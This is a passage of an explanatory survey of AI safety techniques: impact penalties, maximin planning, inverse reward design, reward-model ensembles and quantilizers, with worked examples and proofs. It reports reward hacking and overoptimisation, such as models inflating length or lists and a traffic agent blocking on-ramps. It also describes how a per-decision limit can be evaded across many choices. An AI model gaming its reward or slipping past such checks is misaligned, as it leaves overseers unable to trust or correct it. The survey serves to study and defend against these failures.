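| Build patterns | 28% | Higher than PPO's |
| Remove patterns | About 75% | About the same |
| Build patterns among more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Build patterns while new cells appear at random | 39% | 111% of PPO's |

The penalty did not always reduce the reward, perhaps because it happened to help the agent learn. A cruder method, which penalised the agent for every cell that differed from its starting value, caused fewer side effects than AUP in the second and third tasks. Nothing changed by itself in those worlds, so the starting state was a good baseline. In worlds where new cells appeared at random, the agent with the cruder penalty wandered about and usually earned no reward.

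Turner and colleagues tested these agents on the same levels they had trained on, eight at a time. In separate trials, side effects tended to increase with the number of levels, although even the worst version of AUP caused fewer than PPO. Using four or eight auxiliary rewards worked poorly, and the researchers could not explain why. When they raised the final λ from 0.1 to 0.5, the agent became more cautious, and at still higher values it stopped moving.

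### Adjusting the penalty after each harm

SafeLife agents were small networks trained from scratch on one game, and AUP needed a million steps to learn a single auxiliary value. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) adapts AUP to agents built on language models. It replaces the auxiliary values with scores from several overseers, which may be smaller models or simple rules. Each overseer scores both the proposed action and a cautious default action, and the penalty is the sum of the differences between these two scores across all overseers. The agent takes the action for which the agent's own score minus λ times the penalty is highest.

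Their main contribution is a rule for setting λ. After each step someone observes a loss ℓ between 0 and 1, where 0 means no harm, and the system updates

λ(new) = λ(old) + η(ℓ − α).

Here α is the rate of harm the principal will accept and η is a step size. If α is 0.1, a violation with a loss of 1 raises λ by 0.9η, and a safe step lowers it by 0.1η, so nine safe steps undo one violation.

Let λ_max be the level at which the penalty outweighs anything the agent could gain by departing from the default. Overman and Bayati prove that if λ starts at λ₀, no more than one step size above λ_max, the average loss over the first *T* steps is at most

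α + ((λ_max − λ₀)/η + 1)/*T*.

In the proof, λ changes over *T* steps by η times the total loss minus α*T*. The average loss can therefore stay above α only if λ keeps rising. But once λ reaches λ_max, the agent always takes the default action, which is assumed to cause no loss, and λ falls again. The proof doesn't depend on how likely different situations are, so it holds even if an adversary chooses them.

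Suppose the courier agent faces the same choice every day, doing nothing is the default, and residents complain exactly when it takes the Fast plan. Let η and α both be 0.1 and let λ start at 0. The agent takes the Fast plan for fifteen days, until λ reaches 1.35 and passes the threshold of 4/3. After two days on the Careful plan, λ is below the threshold again, and from then on the agent takes the Fast plan one day in ten, for a total of 24 Fast days in the first 100. If the principal instead starts λ at 6, the level at which the agent does nothing, the agent waits 467 days before its first Fast day. Either way, the agent ends up causing complaints at the rate the principal said she would accept, even though the Careful plan would cause none.

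Overman and Bayati tested the method on MACHIAVELLI, a collection of text adventure games annotated for 13 kinds of ethical violation, such as stealing and deception. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored the available actions, usually about five, on how well they served the game's objectives. Five overseers based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, each scored the actions on one concern, such as honesty or preventing harm. Sonnet counted the violations in separate calls. The games have no "do nothing" action, so the default was the action with the fewest violations, and the loss was the number of violations above that minimum. These are the results for *Hero of Kendrickstone*, from ten runs of 100 steps each.

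| Setting | Violation rate | Game reward |
|---|---|---|
| Always the default action | 0% | 35.0 |
| Target 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 |
| Target 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 |
| Target 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 |
| No penalty | 21.5% | 54.0 |

The violation rates came close to the targets. With a 15 per cent target, the agent committed about two fifths fewer violations than with no penalty and earned about the same reward, allowing for variation of 7 or 8 points in the rewards. With a 5 per cent target, the principal gave up more than a quarter of the reward.

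The method needs someone to recognise each harm after it happens. In the games, a model checked for violations using a published list of 13 kinds. A harm that nobody recognises counts as a safe step and lowers λ, so the agent becomes less cautious as it does damage. Late reports and random errors weaken the bound only temporarily, but if the observer consistently misses something, the error in the bound is permanent. Still, recognising a harm is often easier than predicting it. The loss of PocketOS's database was obvious, but only once it was too late to prevent. Overman and Bayati acknowledge that a limit on the average is not well suited to very rare catastrophes.

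The overseers also have to notice that a harmful action differs from the default before the agent takes it. If the action gets nearly the same scores as the default, λ must be very high to prevent it, and at that level the agent will also give up many useful actions that the overseers merely found unusual.

### Value judgements and large effects

Lindner and colleagues argue that the size of a change is a poor guide to whether it is bad. They describe an AI that runs a chemical plant and is penalised for the mass of waste it releases. If one reaction gives off ten tonnes of oxygen and another gives off one tonne of poison, the AI is penalised less for the poison. No value of λ fixes this, because raising λ only brings the AI closer to shutting the plant down. The same penalty would discourage the AI from removing carbon dioxide from the air, even if it could do so at no cost.

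Naiff and Goel give a more extreme example, in which an AI calculates that its actions will shift the Earth's orbit very slightly, and that after a billion years the planets will be far from where they would otherwise have been. Killing everyone on Earth would displace a trivial amount of mass in comparison. They conclude that any useful measure of impact must include some account of what people value.

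AUP partly addresses this, since its auxiliary rewards can reflect what the designer cares about. But then she has to choose rewards that cover everything important, which is the difficulty she was trying to avoid. Random rewards worked in gridworlds and SafeLife, which is evidence that she may not need to choose very carefully. However, the harms in those worlds were mostly broken or trapped objects, which a measure of lost options should detect, and the same measure might not distinguish poison from oxygen.

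Chaotic environments pose a further problem because any action, even an ordinary movement, eventually changes the weather. An agent that can predict this is penalised heavily for everything it does. If the designer lowers λ until the agent starts to move, the penalty may no longer prevent real harm. Lindner and colleagues recommend returning to Armstrong and Levinstein's idea of comparing probabilities instead of single predicted histories. If a storm is about as likely with the agent as without it, the agent should not be penalised for the storm. They knew of no working method based on this idea.

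Even with a good measure, the designer has to find λ. The obvious procedure is to start high and reduce it until the agent does something useful, which is safe only if the agent has a mild and useful plan available. Armstrong and Levinstein warn that she might lower λ a million times with no effect before the next reduction takes the agent straight from inaction to danger. This happens in the courier example if the Careful plan is removed. The agent then does nothing while λ is above 2.5 and takes the Fast plan as soon as it is lower.

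Some tasks also require a large impact. An AI penalised for every change will not cure a disease or deflect an asteroid unless λ is small, in which case it has little reason to avoid other large changes. Armstrong and Levinstein reply that a principal usually knows which large effect she wants, even if she can't list the ones she doesn't want, so she can exempt it from the penalty. For example, she could leave the content of the AI's written advice out of the impact measure. The penalty then discourages the AI from influencing the world in any other way, but it doesn't make the advice safe.

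One of their proposals uses two AIs to aim a laser at an asteroid. One AI works out the horizontal coordinate and the other the vertical. Each is penalised only for the impact it would have if the other had never been switched on. The laser would then miss, so giving the correct coordinate incurs little penalty. In reality both AIs are on, and the laser hits. The scheme works only if neither AI discovers that the other is on, which limits it to systems that produce an answer and then make no further observations.

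Lindner and colleagues suggest a more practical use for the penalty when a task seems to require a large change. The agent could treat a high penalty as a signal to stop and ask its designer, instead of subtracting it from the reward. The designer would then have to judge only the change the agent is asking about, and a crude measure might be good enough to decide when to ask. The measure would still have to detect that change without flagging every ordinary action, because a designer who gets that many questions will soon stop reading them.

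## Planning for the worst reward in a set

A principal who doesn't know what price λ to put on disturbance can instead give the agent her whole utility set *U* and have it plan by maximin. The agent then looks for the plan π that achieves

max over π of min over *u* in *U* of *u*(π).

Planning for the worst reward in a set is a game against an imaginary opponent. The agent chooses a plan, and the opponent then picks the utility that gives the plan its lowest value, from a set that excludes any utility the principal has ruled out. If the principal's true utility is in the set, she gets at least the value of the game.

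This approach assumes that only the designer's utility is unknown. The agent has to follow the rule, and it has to predict correctly what each plan will do, because the opponent chooses among utilities, not among theories of how the world works.

### The courier example under maximin

In the courier example, no plan gets better as *w*, the harm per unit of disturbance, goes up, so the opponent always picks the highest *w* that the principal has not ruled out.

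| Highest possible *w* | Worst case of Nothing | Of Careful | Of Fast | Plan chosen | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0 | −2 | −22 | Nothing | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | −10 | Careful | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 5 | 6 | Fast | 6 |

The agent starts to work when the highest possible *w* drops below 6, and switches to the Fast plan when it drops below 4/3. These are the same thresholds as for λ, because planning for the worst *w* is equivalent to using that *w* as the penalty on disturbance. With maximin, the principal doesn't have to pick λ, but she does have to justify the upper end of her range for *w*.

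Learning that *w* is at least 2 would not change the agent's choice, but learning that it is at most 5 would make the agent work instead of doing nothing. The designer would then give up 4 rather than 10 if disturbance turned out to be harmless.

If every utility in the set assigns zero to inaction, the agent acts only when some plan does better than inaction under all of them. A single utility under which no plan does better than inaction is therefore enough to stop the agent. The principal in Proposition 3, who had to switch her agent off at once, faced a similar problem, although her uncertainty was about the agent's behaviour.

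Choosing randomly between plans can sometimes avoid a veto. Suppose the courier can drive past a school or past a hospital, and the principal knows that noise matters at exactly one of them. A trip is worth 4 to her if it passes the place where noise doesn't matter and −2 if it passes the other. Either route has a worst case of −2, so the courier stays at home. If it picks the route by tossing a coin, the trip is worth 1 on average whichever place is sensitive. Randomizing doesn't help in the original example, because the same *w* is worst for every plan.

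In *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization*, Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare (2020) give a reason to plan for the lowest estimate instead of the average one, and it applies to any choice based on estimates. They prove that the loss from picking the plan with the highest estimate is at most the sum of two parts. The first is small if at least one good plan has an estimate that isn't far too low. The second is the largest overestimate of any plan. An agent that compares millions of plans is quite likely to find one that it overestimates, and most plans are bad. Maximin removes the second part, provided the true utility is in the set, because a plan's lowest score is then never above its true value. The first part remains, and it grows as the set gets larger. Buckman and colleagues study uncertainty that comes from having too little data about an environment. They made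 the degree of pessimism adjustable in their algorithms, and they expect the best setting to lie between none and full.

### Treating the written reward as evidence

A principal can sometimes state her utility set directly, as with the range for *w*. More often she has only a proxy reward and suspects it is incomplete. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) gets a set from the proxy by considering rewards that have a given correlation with it. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, instead ask what the designer had in mind when she wrote the proxy.

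Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a robot that has to reach a target. Its designer expects dirt paths and grass, and writes a reward for getting to the target quickly while keeping off the grass. Then the robot meets lava. The reward gives lava some value, perhaps zero, but only by accident, because she never tested the robot anywhere that had lava. The only skill they assume she has is choosing a reward that works in the training environment.

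In their model, the reward for a path is a weighted sum of its features, such as the number of steps on grass. Let *v* be the true weights and *d* the weights the designer wrote down. Let φ(*d*) be the average feature totals of a robot that pursues *d* in the training environment. The probability that she writes *d* is then

P(*d* | *v*) ∝ exp(β *v*·φ(*d*)).

The product *v*·φ(*d*) is the true reward that her written reward would earn in training, and β measures how good she is at writing rewards. By Bayes' rule, a robot that has been given *d* should believe

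P(*v* | *d*) ∝ P(*v*) exp(β *v*·φ(*d*)) / *Z*(*v*),

where *Z*(*v*) adds up the exponential over all the rewards she might have written. Without this division, the robot would favour true rewards that give high marks to every path.

The training environment has no lava, so the lava entry of φ(*d*) is zero whatever reward the designer writes. The weight on lava therefore drops out of both the exponential and *Z*, and seeing the reward doesn't change the robot's belief about lava. A robot using inverse reward design thus learns nothing from a zero for lava in the reward, whereas a robot that reads the reward literally treats that zero as a fact.

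The robot still has to act on this uncertainty. If it maximised its average reward, the good and bad possibilities for lava might cancel out. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead draw a sample of weights *v*₁, *v*₂, … from the robot's beliefs and have it choose the path ξ, with feature totals φ(ξ), that achieves

max over ξ of min over *i* of *v_i*·φ(ξ).

In a made-up example, each step has a reward of −1, and a robot can take a four-step shortcut with one step on lava or an eight-step detour that avoids it. If the sampled weights for lava run from −10 to 10, the shortcut's worst total reward is −14 and the detour's is −8, so the robot takes the detour. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that this is a limitation, because the robot would also avoid the unfamiliar terrain if it were a pot of gold. They expect the robot will need to ask its designer questions.

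The researchers tested the method in a gridworld called Lavaland. The training map was 70 per cent dirt and 30 per cent grass, while the test maps were 5 per cent lava, 66.5 per cent dirt and 28.5 per cent grass. The researchers counted how often the robot's path entered a lava cell. In the easy version, the robot had a feature for each type of terrain, including lava. In a variant, the robot had two sensors that always agreed in training, but during the test one sensor read lava as the target and the other read it as grass.

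The hard version had no feature for lava. The robot saw 50 numbers for each cell, drawn from a distribution that depended on the terrain. The designer wanted rewards of 1 for the target, 0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass. She either fitted a linear reward to 1,000 examples of these three terrains or trained a classifier to recognise them and defined the reward on its output.

Inverse reward design reduced the number of paths through lava in all these versions, and in the easy ones the robot reliably avoided the lava. With two sensors, the robot went to a target that both sensors agreed on. All the robots did worse with the classifier, which can only label each lava cell as dirt, grass or target, and is fairly likely to label at least one as the target.

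The planner worked better when the opponent could pick a different *v_i* at every step instead of one for the whole path. This is more pessimistic, but it makes better use of a limited sample, because only one sampled reward has to penalize a given dangerous terrain for the planner to detect the danger. The whole-path version needs a single sampled reward that penalizes every dangerous terrain at once.

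The robot in these tests knew how its world worked and which environment its designer had in mind. It also solved a planning problem for every reward it considered, which is feasible on a small grid but hardly feasible for a language model.

### Ensembles of reward models

Developers of language models usually learn the reward from people's preferences. Raters compare two responses to the same prompt, and a *reward model* learns to predict which one they prefer. The developers then train the language model to score well on the reward model. Beyond some point the score keeps rising while the quality of the responses falls, which researchers call *overoptimisation*. The comparisons don't determine the reward model uniquely, so developers can train an *ensemble* of several reward models and use it as a rough utility set.

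*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) compares three ways to combine the scores: the mean, the minimum (maximin applied to each response separately), and the mean minus λ times the variance. The invented scores below show the difference, with λ set to 0.5.

| Response | Five scores | Mean | Minimum | Mean − 0.5 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
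| A | 4, 4, 4, 4, −1 | 3 | −1 | 1 |
| B | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| C | 5, 5, 5, 5, 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The mean ranks A above B, but the other two rules rank B higher because one model detects a flaw in A. All three rules choose C if it is available, which is disastrous if C is a bad response that all five models mistakenly rate highly.

Coste and colleagues built each ensemble from five reward models trained on the same data with different random seeds. A much larger reward model, with 7 billion parameters, labelled the training comparisons and scored the final responses in place of human judges. In half of the experiments, the researchers flipped a quarter of the labels to approximate how often human raters disagree.

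When used to pick the best of up to 12,500 responses, the ensembles improved the true score over a single reward model by up to about 30 per cent with clean labels and up to about 75 per cent with noisy ones. With noisy labels, averaging the ensemble's rewards still led to overoptimisation, but taking the minimum or penalising variance did not. In reinforcement learning, the latter two methods reduced overoptimisation but prevented it only when combined with a small penalty (weight 0.01) for moving away from the original model's behaviour. Preventing it with a single reward model required a penalty 20 times as large, which reduced performance considerably.

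Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that all three rules come from one game. The opponent may choose any probabilities for the possible rewards, but pays τ for each unit by which its choice diverges from what the developers believe. The score of a response is then

−τ log(average of *e*^(−*r*/τ)),

where the average runs over the ensemble's scores *r*. If τ is very large the opponent can't afford to change anything, and the score is the mean. If τ is close to zero it is the minimum. In between, response A scores 2.78 when τ is 10, which beats B, and 0.58 when τ is 1, which does not. When the scores follow a bell curve, the formula reduces to the mean minus the variance divided by 2τ. For other distributions this shortcut can be too harsh. With λ above 1, the variance penalty puts A below −1, a score lower than any member of the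 ensemble gave it.

The choice between the rules depends on how wrong the developers think their reward models could be. Taking the minimum makes sense if they think the models could be arbitrarily wrong in some direction, but it discards all the information from the other models in the set.

### Errors that every member shares

Response C is a realistic problem. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tried to make ensembles more varied by varying the pretraining. At each of three sizes, they pretrained five language models from scratch with different random seeds and turned each one into five reward models. An ensemble could combine models with different pretraining or models that differed only in the last stage of training.

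In a test on summarising Reddit posts, ensembles of reward models worked better when their members didn't share pretraining. The researchers picked the best of up to 64 summaries and compared it with one from the starting model. A larger reward model rated the chosen summary higher 85.3 per cent of the time when they chose with a single reward model, 87.3 per cent with an ensemble whose members shared pretraining, and 90 per cent with one whose members didn't. These figures are for ensembles that used the mean of their members' rewards. Using the minimum did worse overall, though slightly better with smaller reward models.

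But even the more varied ensembles failed to prevent some faults. About 8 per cent of the responses in the training comparisons for a helpful assistant contained lists, but after reinforcement learning against the ensemble, roughly half of the assistant's answers did. Summaries doubled in length when the goal was quality. When the goal was factual accuracy, they became shorter and left out numbers, presumably because a vague summary is hard to get wrong. An ensemble can reveal a fault only when its members disagree, and these reward models had all learned the same associations and extrapolated in the same direction far from their training data.

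Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove that no analysis of the scores alone can detect an error shared by every model in the ensemble. Each score is the response's true quality plus that model's error, so adding any amount *h* to the true quality and subtracting *h* from every model's error leaves all the scores unchanged. Detecting a shared error therefore requires other evidence, such as a test that checks the answer.

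They also calculate how little a correlated ensemble adds. If *J* models have errors of equal variance and average correlation ρ, their mean is as accurate as that of

*J* / (1 + (*J* − 1)ρ)

independent models. In their measurements, four models were worth about 1.5. This corresponds to a correlation of about 0.56, at which even an unlimited number of models would be worth only 1.8. The true position may be somewhat better, because they measured errors against another model's judgement, and noise in that yardstick looks just like an error that all the members share.

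The remaining error grows slowly with more search. Under their assumptions about the errors, picking the best of *K* responses overstates quality on average by at most √(2 log *K*) standard deviations of the ensemble's error, apart from any constant offset. This bound is 2.6 standard deviations for 32 responses and 4.3 for the 12,500 that Coste and colleagues used.

Using models from different developers doesn't reliably solve the problem either. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a model on the average verdict of four evaluators from different families. The model's accuracy on school mathematics problems improved at first, then fell while the ensemble's reward kept rising. That experiment used the average, so the minimum might have delayed the decline. Afrin and Shihab compared the mean and the minimum of five judges on 120 such problems, with 32 candidate answers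 to each from a weak model. The mean picked a correct answer for 10 per cent of the problems and the minimum for 10.8 per cent, a difference well within the noise, although about 37 per cent of the problems had a correct answer among the candidates.

### Pessimism without an ensemble

Some recent methods are pessimistic without using an ensemble. Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, train a single reward model as the opponent in the game. It learns to give low scores to whatever the language model currently does to earn reward, but is penalized for mispredicting the human comparisons. In effect, the utility set contains every reward the network can represent, and the penalty keeps the opponent close to those that fit the data.

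A model trained on this pessimistic reward, without any penalty for leaving familiar behaviour, wrote summaries that a judge preferred to human ones 40.8 per cent of the time. With an ordinary reward model and no penalty, the figure was 7.2 per cent. But developers normally use such a penalty, and it raised the ordinary reward model's figure to 40.2 per cent. In this test, the pessimistic reward therefore mostly substituted for the penalty. In a second task, writing positive film reviews, the pessimistic reward scored 98.3, compared with 95.0 for the best alternative.

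In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) address the responses an ensemble helps with least, those unlike anything in training. They train a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on ordinary responses. The network predicts poorly on unusual responses, so they subtract a multiple of its prediction error from the reward. When they used this adjusted reward to pick the best of 512 answers to each school mathematics problem, 81.1 per cent of the chosen answers were correct, compared with 71.5 per cent for the reward model alone.

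On a set of harder reasoning tasks, which the small network had never seen, the result was 11.0 per cent against 1.7. Ignoring the reward model and taking the most typical answer gave 22.1 per cent, so using the reward model made the result worse. On the mathematics problems the reward model helped, and relying on caution alone was slightly worse than the best mixture of caution and reward. So a designer can't tell how much caution she needs without knowing how bad her reward model is.

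These experiments used language models with 1 to 3 billion parameters, far smaller than current commercial systems. They show fairly consistently that pessimism delays or reduces overoptimisation, but not that it protects against a harm that neither the raters nor the reward models have detected.

### The true utility has to be in the set

Maximin's guarantee holds only if the set contains the true reward. Suppose the principal in the courier example is sure that *w* is at most 5, but it is really 8. The agent takes the Careful plan, which was supposed to guarantee the principal at least 1, and she ends up with −2.

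The exact condition is that, for the plan the agent chooses, at least one member of the set gives a score no higher than the true utility. This is slightly weaker than requiring the set to contain the true utility, and the member can differ from plan to plan. Coste and colleagues rely on this condition when they argue that using the minimum prevents overoptimisation as long as at least one reward model does not overestimate the response.

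This gives the principal some protection against harms she never thought of. Suppose her range for *w* goes up to 5 but the true value is 2. The Careful plan is then worth 4 to her but guarantees only 1, so it could do unlisted harm worth up to 3 without breaking the guarantee. This margin comes from her being too pessimistic about disturbance, and nothing ensures that it is large enough. Inaction has no margin, because its disturbance is zero. If a patient is waiting for one of the parcels, doing nothing does not guarantee the principal a utility of 0.

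It is harder to check that the set contains a correct reward when the rewards are learned. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that if the robot in Lavaland saw terrain only as colour values, probably no weighted sum of those values would represent what the designer wants. Every reward in the set would then be wrong, and a larger sample would not help. Xu and colleagues assume that their network can represent the true reward. Under that assumption, they prove a bound on how far their policy can fall behind any other policy that the comparisons cover well. The bound shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons.

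### The rewards need a common zero and scale

Adding 20 to the reward of every plan does not change the behaviour of an agent that maximises a single reward. Maximin compares scores from different rewards, so adding 20 to only one of those rewards can change which plan it selects. The two extreme members of the courier set, *w* = 0 and *w* = 5, are enough to illustrate this.

| Utility | Nothing | Careful | Fast |
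|---|---|---|---|
| *w* = 0 | 0 | 6 | 10 |
| *w* = 5 | 0 | 1 | −10 |
| *w* = 5, with 20 added | 20 | 21 | 10 |

With the first two rows, the plans' worst-case scores are 0, 1 and −10, so the agent takes the Careful plan. With the first and third rows, they are 0, 6 and 10, so it takes the Fast plan. The third row ranks the plans in the same order as the second, but its scores are so high that the opponent never chooses it, and its warning about disturbance has no effect.

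The scale of each utility also affects which plan has the better worst case. Suppose one utility gives plan A a 3 and plan B a 5, and another gives plan A a 4 and plan B a 2. Plan A has the better worst case, 3 against 2. If we multiply the second utility by 10, plan B has the better worst case, 5 against 3.

This is a practical problem for reward models because human comparisons give information only about differences in reward. Adding any constant to a model's scores for a given prompt leaves its predictions of those comparisons unchanged. Eisenstein and colleagues note that if the models in an ensemble have different constants, their minimum and median scores are "meaningless". They therefore add a small training term that pushes the sum of the two scores in each comparison towards zero. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*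 (2026) sets the zero point by centring the rewards for each prompt before taking the minimum, and Xu and colleagues set it by scoring each policy relative to a reference policy.

*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) puts five reward models on a common scale before combining them, by subtracting each model's running average from its scores and dividing by its standard deviation. This gives the scores the same spread, but a point on one model may still be worth more to the principal than a point on another. When the raw scores don't have comparable units, Afrin and Shihab recommend calibrating the models against a common target on separate data.

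The choice of zero point also determines what the agent does when it is unsure. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried several reference points in Lavaland. If every reward function assigns zero to the starting position, a robot that knows too little stays where it is. If zero is set to the average behaviour from training, the robot tries to reproduce that behaviour as closely as the new map allows. The second choice worked best in their tests, probably because the test maps nearly always had a route like those in training.

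## Staying close to behaviour already known to be acceptable

The unsure robot in Lavaland did best when its zero point made it fall back on the behaviour it knew from training. In several schemes that build on this idea, the principal picks a *reference policy*, such as the way experienced people do the job, and limits how far the agent can depart from it. She doesn't have to list the harms or say how bad they are, because she relies on ordinary behaviour, whatever its faults, rarely ending in disaster.

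These schemes help a principal who doesn't know her own utility or how the world works. If human cleaners rarely poison the pond, an agent that behaves much as they do will rarely poison it, even if nobody knows where the drain leads. But the schemes work only if the agent follows the rule and someone knows what the reference policy would do.

### Picking at random from the best ordinary plans

Jessica Taylor proposed the *quantilizer* in a paper for a 2016 workshop. *New paper* (2015), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety nonprofit, summarises her paper. A quantilizer takes the plans that the reference policy might choose and ranks them by proxy reward. It then picks at random from the top fraction *q*, keeping the plans' relative probabilities the same as under the reference policy. When *q* is 1, it copies the reference policy, and as *q* shrinks towards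 zero, it becomes an ordinary maximiser.

Let *p*(*a*) be the probability that the reference policy picks plan *a*, and *P*(*a*) the probability that the quantilizer does. The quantilizer keeps plans that together make up a fraction *q* of the reference policy's choices, and multiplies their probabilities by 1/*q* so that they add up to 1. No plan can therefore become more than 1/*q* times as likely as before, so *P*(*a*) ≤ *p*(*a*)/*q*. Now take any cost *c*(*a*) that is never negative, multiply both sides by it and add up over all plans:

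Σ *P*(*a*)*c*(*a*) ≤ (1/*q*) Σ *p*(*a*)*c*(*a*).

The quantilizer's expected cost is at most 1/*q* times the reference policy's. The agent never uses the cost function *c*, so the limit covers harms nobody has thought of. If people cause a catastrophe with one plan in 100,000, a quantilizer with *q* of 1 per cent does so with at most one plan in 1,000. It reaches that rate only if every catastrophic plan scores in the top 1 per cent.

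No other rule with the same protection earns more proxy reward than the quantilizer. A rule that assigned a plan *a* more probability than *p*(*a*)/*q* would break the limit if only that plan were harmful, so every rule with this protection must keep each plan within that cap. The quantilizer gives plans the maximum probability the cap allows, starting with those that have the highest proxy reward, until the probabilities add up to 1.

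A principal who can put a ceiling on the average harm of ordinary behaviour can work out the best *q*. Suppose the reference policy's plans have proxy rewards spread evenly between 0 and 1, and true utility is the proxy reward minus an unlisted cost that averages *k* under the reference policy. The quantilizer's proxy reward averages 1 − *q*/2, so its true utility is at least

1 − *q*/2 − *k*/*q*.

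The guarantee is highest when *q* = √(2*k*). If *k* is 0.001, the best *q* is about 4.5 per cent and the guarantee is 0.955, compared with 0.499 for copying the reference policy. If *k* is 0.1, the best *q* is 45 per cent and the guarantee is 0.55. The post *when to use quantilization* defends assuming such a ceiling on the grounds that a teacher may forget some possible failures when writing the reward, but should not forget the mistakes she often makes herself.

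The quantilizer gives up more performance for robustness when good plans are rare. In this example they are common, so it gives up little. But the cap applies to brilliant plans as well as terrible ones. If people would think of the best plan one time in a million, the 1 per cent quantilizer picks it at most one time in 10,000.

Developers do something similar when they draw *N* responses from a language model and keep the highest-scoring one. A response can be chosen only if it is among the *N* draws, so it is at most *N* times as likely to be chosen as it was to appear in a single draw. Here *N* corresponds to 1/*q*. The limit is weak for the 12,500 draws that Coste and colleagues used.

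In the courier example, suppose human couriers take the Careful plan nine times in ten and the Fast plan otherwise. With *q* at one half, the quantilizer takes the Fast plan one time in five. Expected task value rises from 6.4 to 6.8 and expected disturbance from 1.3 to 1.6, within the limit of 2.6. If *w* is 8, the principal's utility falls from −4 to −6. With *q* at one tenth, the agent always takes the Fast plan and her utility is −22. The limit holds in both cases, but it is a multiple of the harm the couriers already do, and that harm is large if *w* is 8.

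MIRI mentions that quantilizers have a related weakness when ordinary actions tend to have either very good or very bad results. For instance, traders may take large risks that roughly cancel out on average. A quantilizer could multiply their losses by 1/*q* without keeping the gains that offset them.

### Many decisions in a row

The limit applies to each choice separately. With *q* at 1 per cent, an agent can become a hundred times as likely to take a given action in one choice, so over three separate choices it can become a million times as likely to take a particular combination of three actions.

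Suppose an agent decides every minute whether to buy or sell one share, and the reference policy does each half the time. The agent can't make any single decision more than twice as likely as it is under the reference policy. But suppose another computer records the decisions as ones and zeros, and runs the record as a program after a million decisions. The agent could then write any program that fits in a million bits, including a dangerous one that a trader deciding at random would essentially never write.

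If the harms of separate decisions add up, the total is at most 1/*q* times the reference policy's total. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* uses an independence assumption of this kind to extend quantilizers to long sequences of actions, and gives an algorithm that computes the policy in polynomial time. The assumption rules out cases like the share-trading example.

The alternative is to apply the rule once, to the whole sequence. This preserves the limit but gives up most of the improvement in performance. If each of 100 decisions has a proxy reward spread evenly between 0 and 1, the reference policy earns 50 on average, and a quantilizer that takes the top 1 per cent of each decision earns 99.5. A quantilizer that takes the top 1 per cent of whole sequences earns only about 57.7, because nearly all of the reference policy's sequences total close to 50.

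### Proxies that track the truth in ordinary conditions

A quantilizer does not exploit the fact that the proxy reward is usually informative. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) start from the idea that designers picture typical behaviour and choose a reward that correlates with success there. In traffic, for example, higher average speeds usually mean shorter journeys. When an agent controlling a few cars maximised average speed, it blocked the on-ramps so that the motorway flowed freely, and the drivers on the ramps waited indefinitely.

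Their definition uses a policy's *occupancy measure*, the share of its time that it spends in each combination of state and action, with later steps counting for less. A proxy is *r*-correlated if its correlation with the true reward, over the states and actions that the reference policy visits, is a positive number *r*. *Reward hacking* occurs when optimising such a proxy produces a policy that earns less true reward than the reference policy. The proxy may be wrong by any amount for states and actions that the reference policy rarely or never visits.

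To measure how far the agent has strayed, let *L* be the number of times more often it visits a given state and action than the reference policy does. The *chi-squared distance* χ² is the average of (*L* − 1)² over the reference policy's visits. It is zero when the two policies visit everything equally often, and 99 for a quantilizer that makes one choice with *q* at 1 per cent. If *g* is the gain in average proxy reward over the reference policy, in standard deviations, Laidlaw and colleagues prove that the gain in true reward is at least

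(1/*r*) × (*g* − √((1 − *r*²)χ²)),

in standard deviations of the true reward. They therefore train the agent on the proxy reward minus a multiple of √χ², with a smaller multiple when the correlation is stronger.

*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng) derives a similar penalty by maximin. The imaginary opponent may pick any reward in the utility set, which contains every reward that has correlation *r* with the proxy under the reference policy.

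They solve the opponent's problem with calculus, but a shorter argument gives the same answer. Scale all rewards so that they average 0 under the reference policy with a standard deviation of 1. A reward with correlation *r* is then *r* times the proxy plus √(1 − *r*²) times a remainder that is uncorrelated with the proxy. The first part earns the agent *rg*. The opponent is free to choose the remainder, and does most damage by making it low wherever the agent goes more often than the reference policy. The change in visits, *L* − 1, has a mean square of χ². Of this, *g*² is due to the agent following the proxy, and the opponent can't exploit that part, because the remainder has to be uncorrelated with the proxy. That leaves χ² − *g*², so

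gain in true reward ≥ *rg* − √(1 − *r*²) × √(χ² − *g*²).

This is Theorem 1 of Liu and colleagues. It requires the true reward to be in the set and the agent to visit only states and actions that the reference policy also visits.

Suppose *r* is 0.8 and the agent's average normalised proxy reward, *g*, is 1. At a chi-squared distance of 2, the guaranteed gain is 0.8 − 0.6 × 1 = 0.2. At a distance of 5, it is 0.8 − 0.6 × 2 = −0.4, so the principal knows only that she loses no more than 0.4. The earlier bound gives 0.19 and −0.43. The newer bound is never worse, but both reach zero at a distance of *g*²/(1 − *r*²), about 2.8 here, so they guarantee an improvement in exactly the same cases.

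A small enough step can be safe in principle. If the agent raises the frequency of each state and action in proportion to its proxy reward, χ² equals *g*² and the opponent cannot reduce the true gain, which is exactly *rg*. An agent choosing among chatbot responses could make this adjustment, but a driving agent cannot visit one stretch of road more often without changing how often it visits the next.

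### Results in five environments

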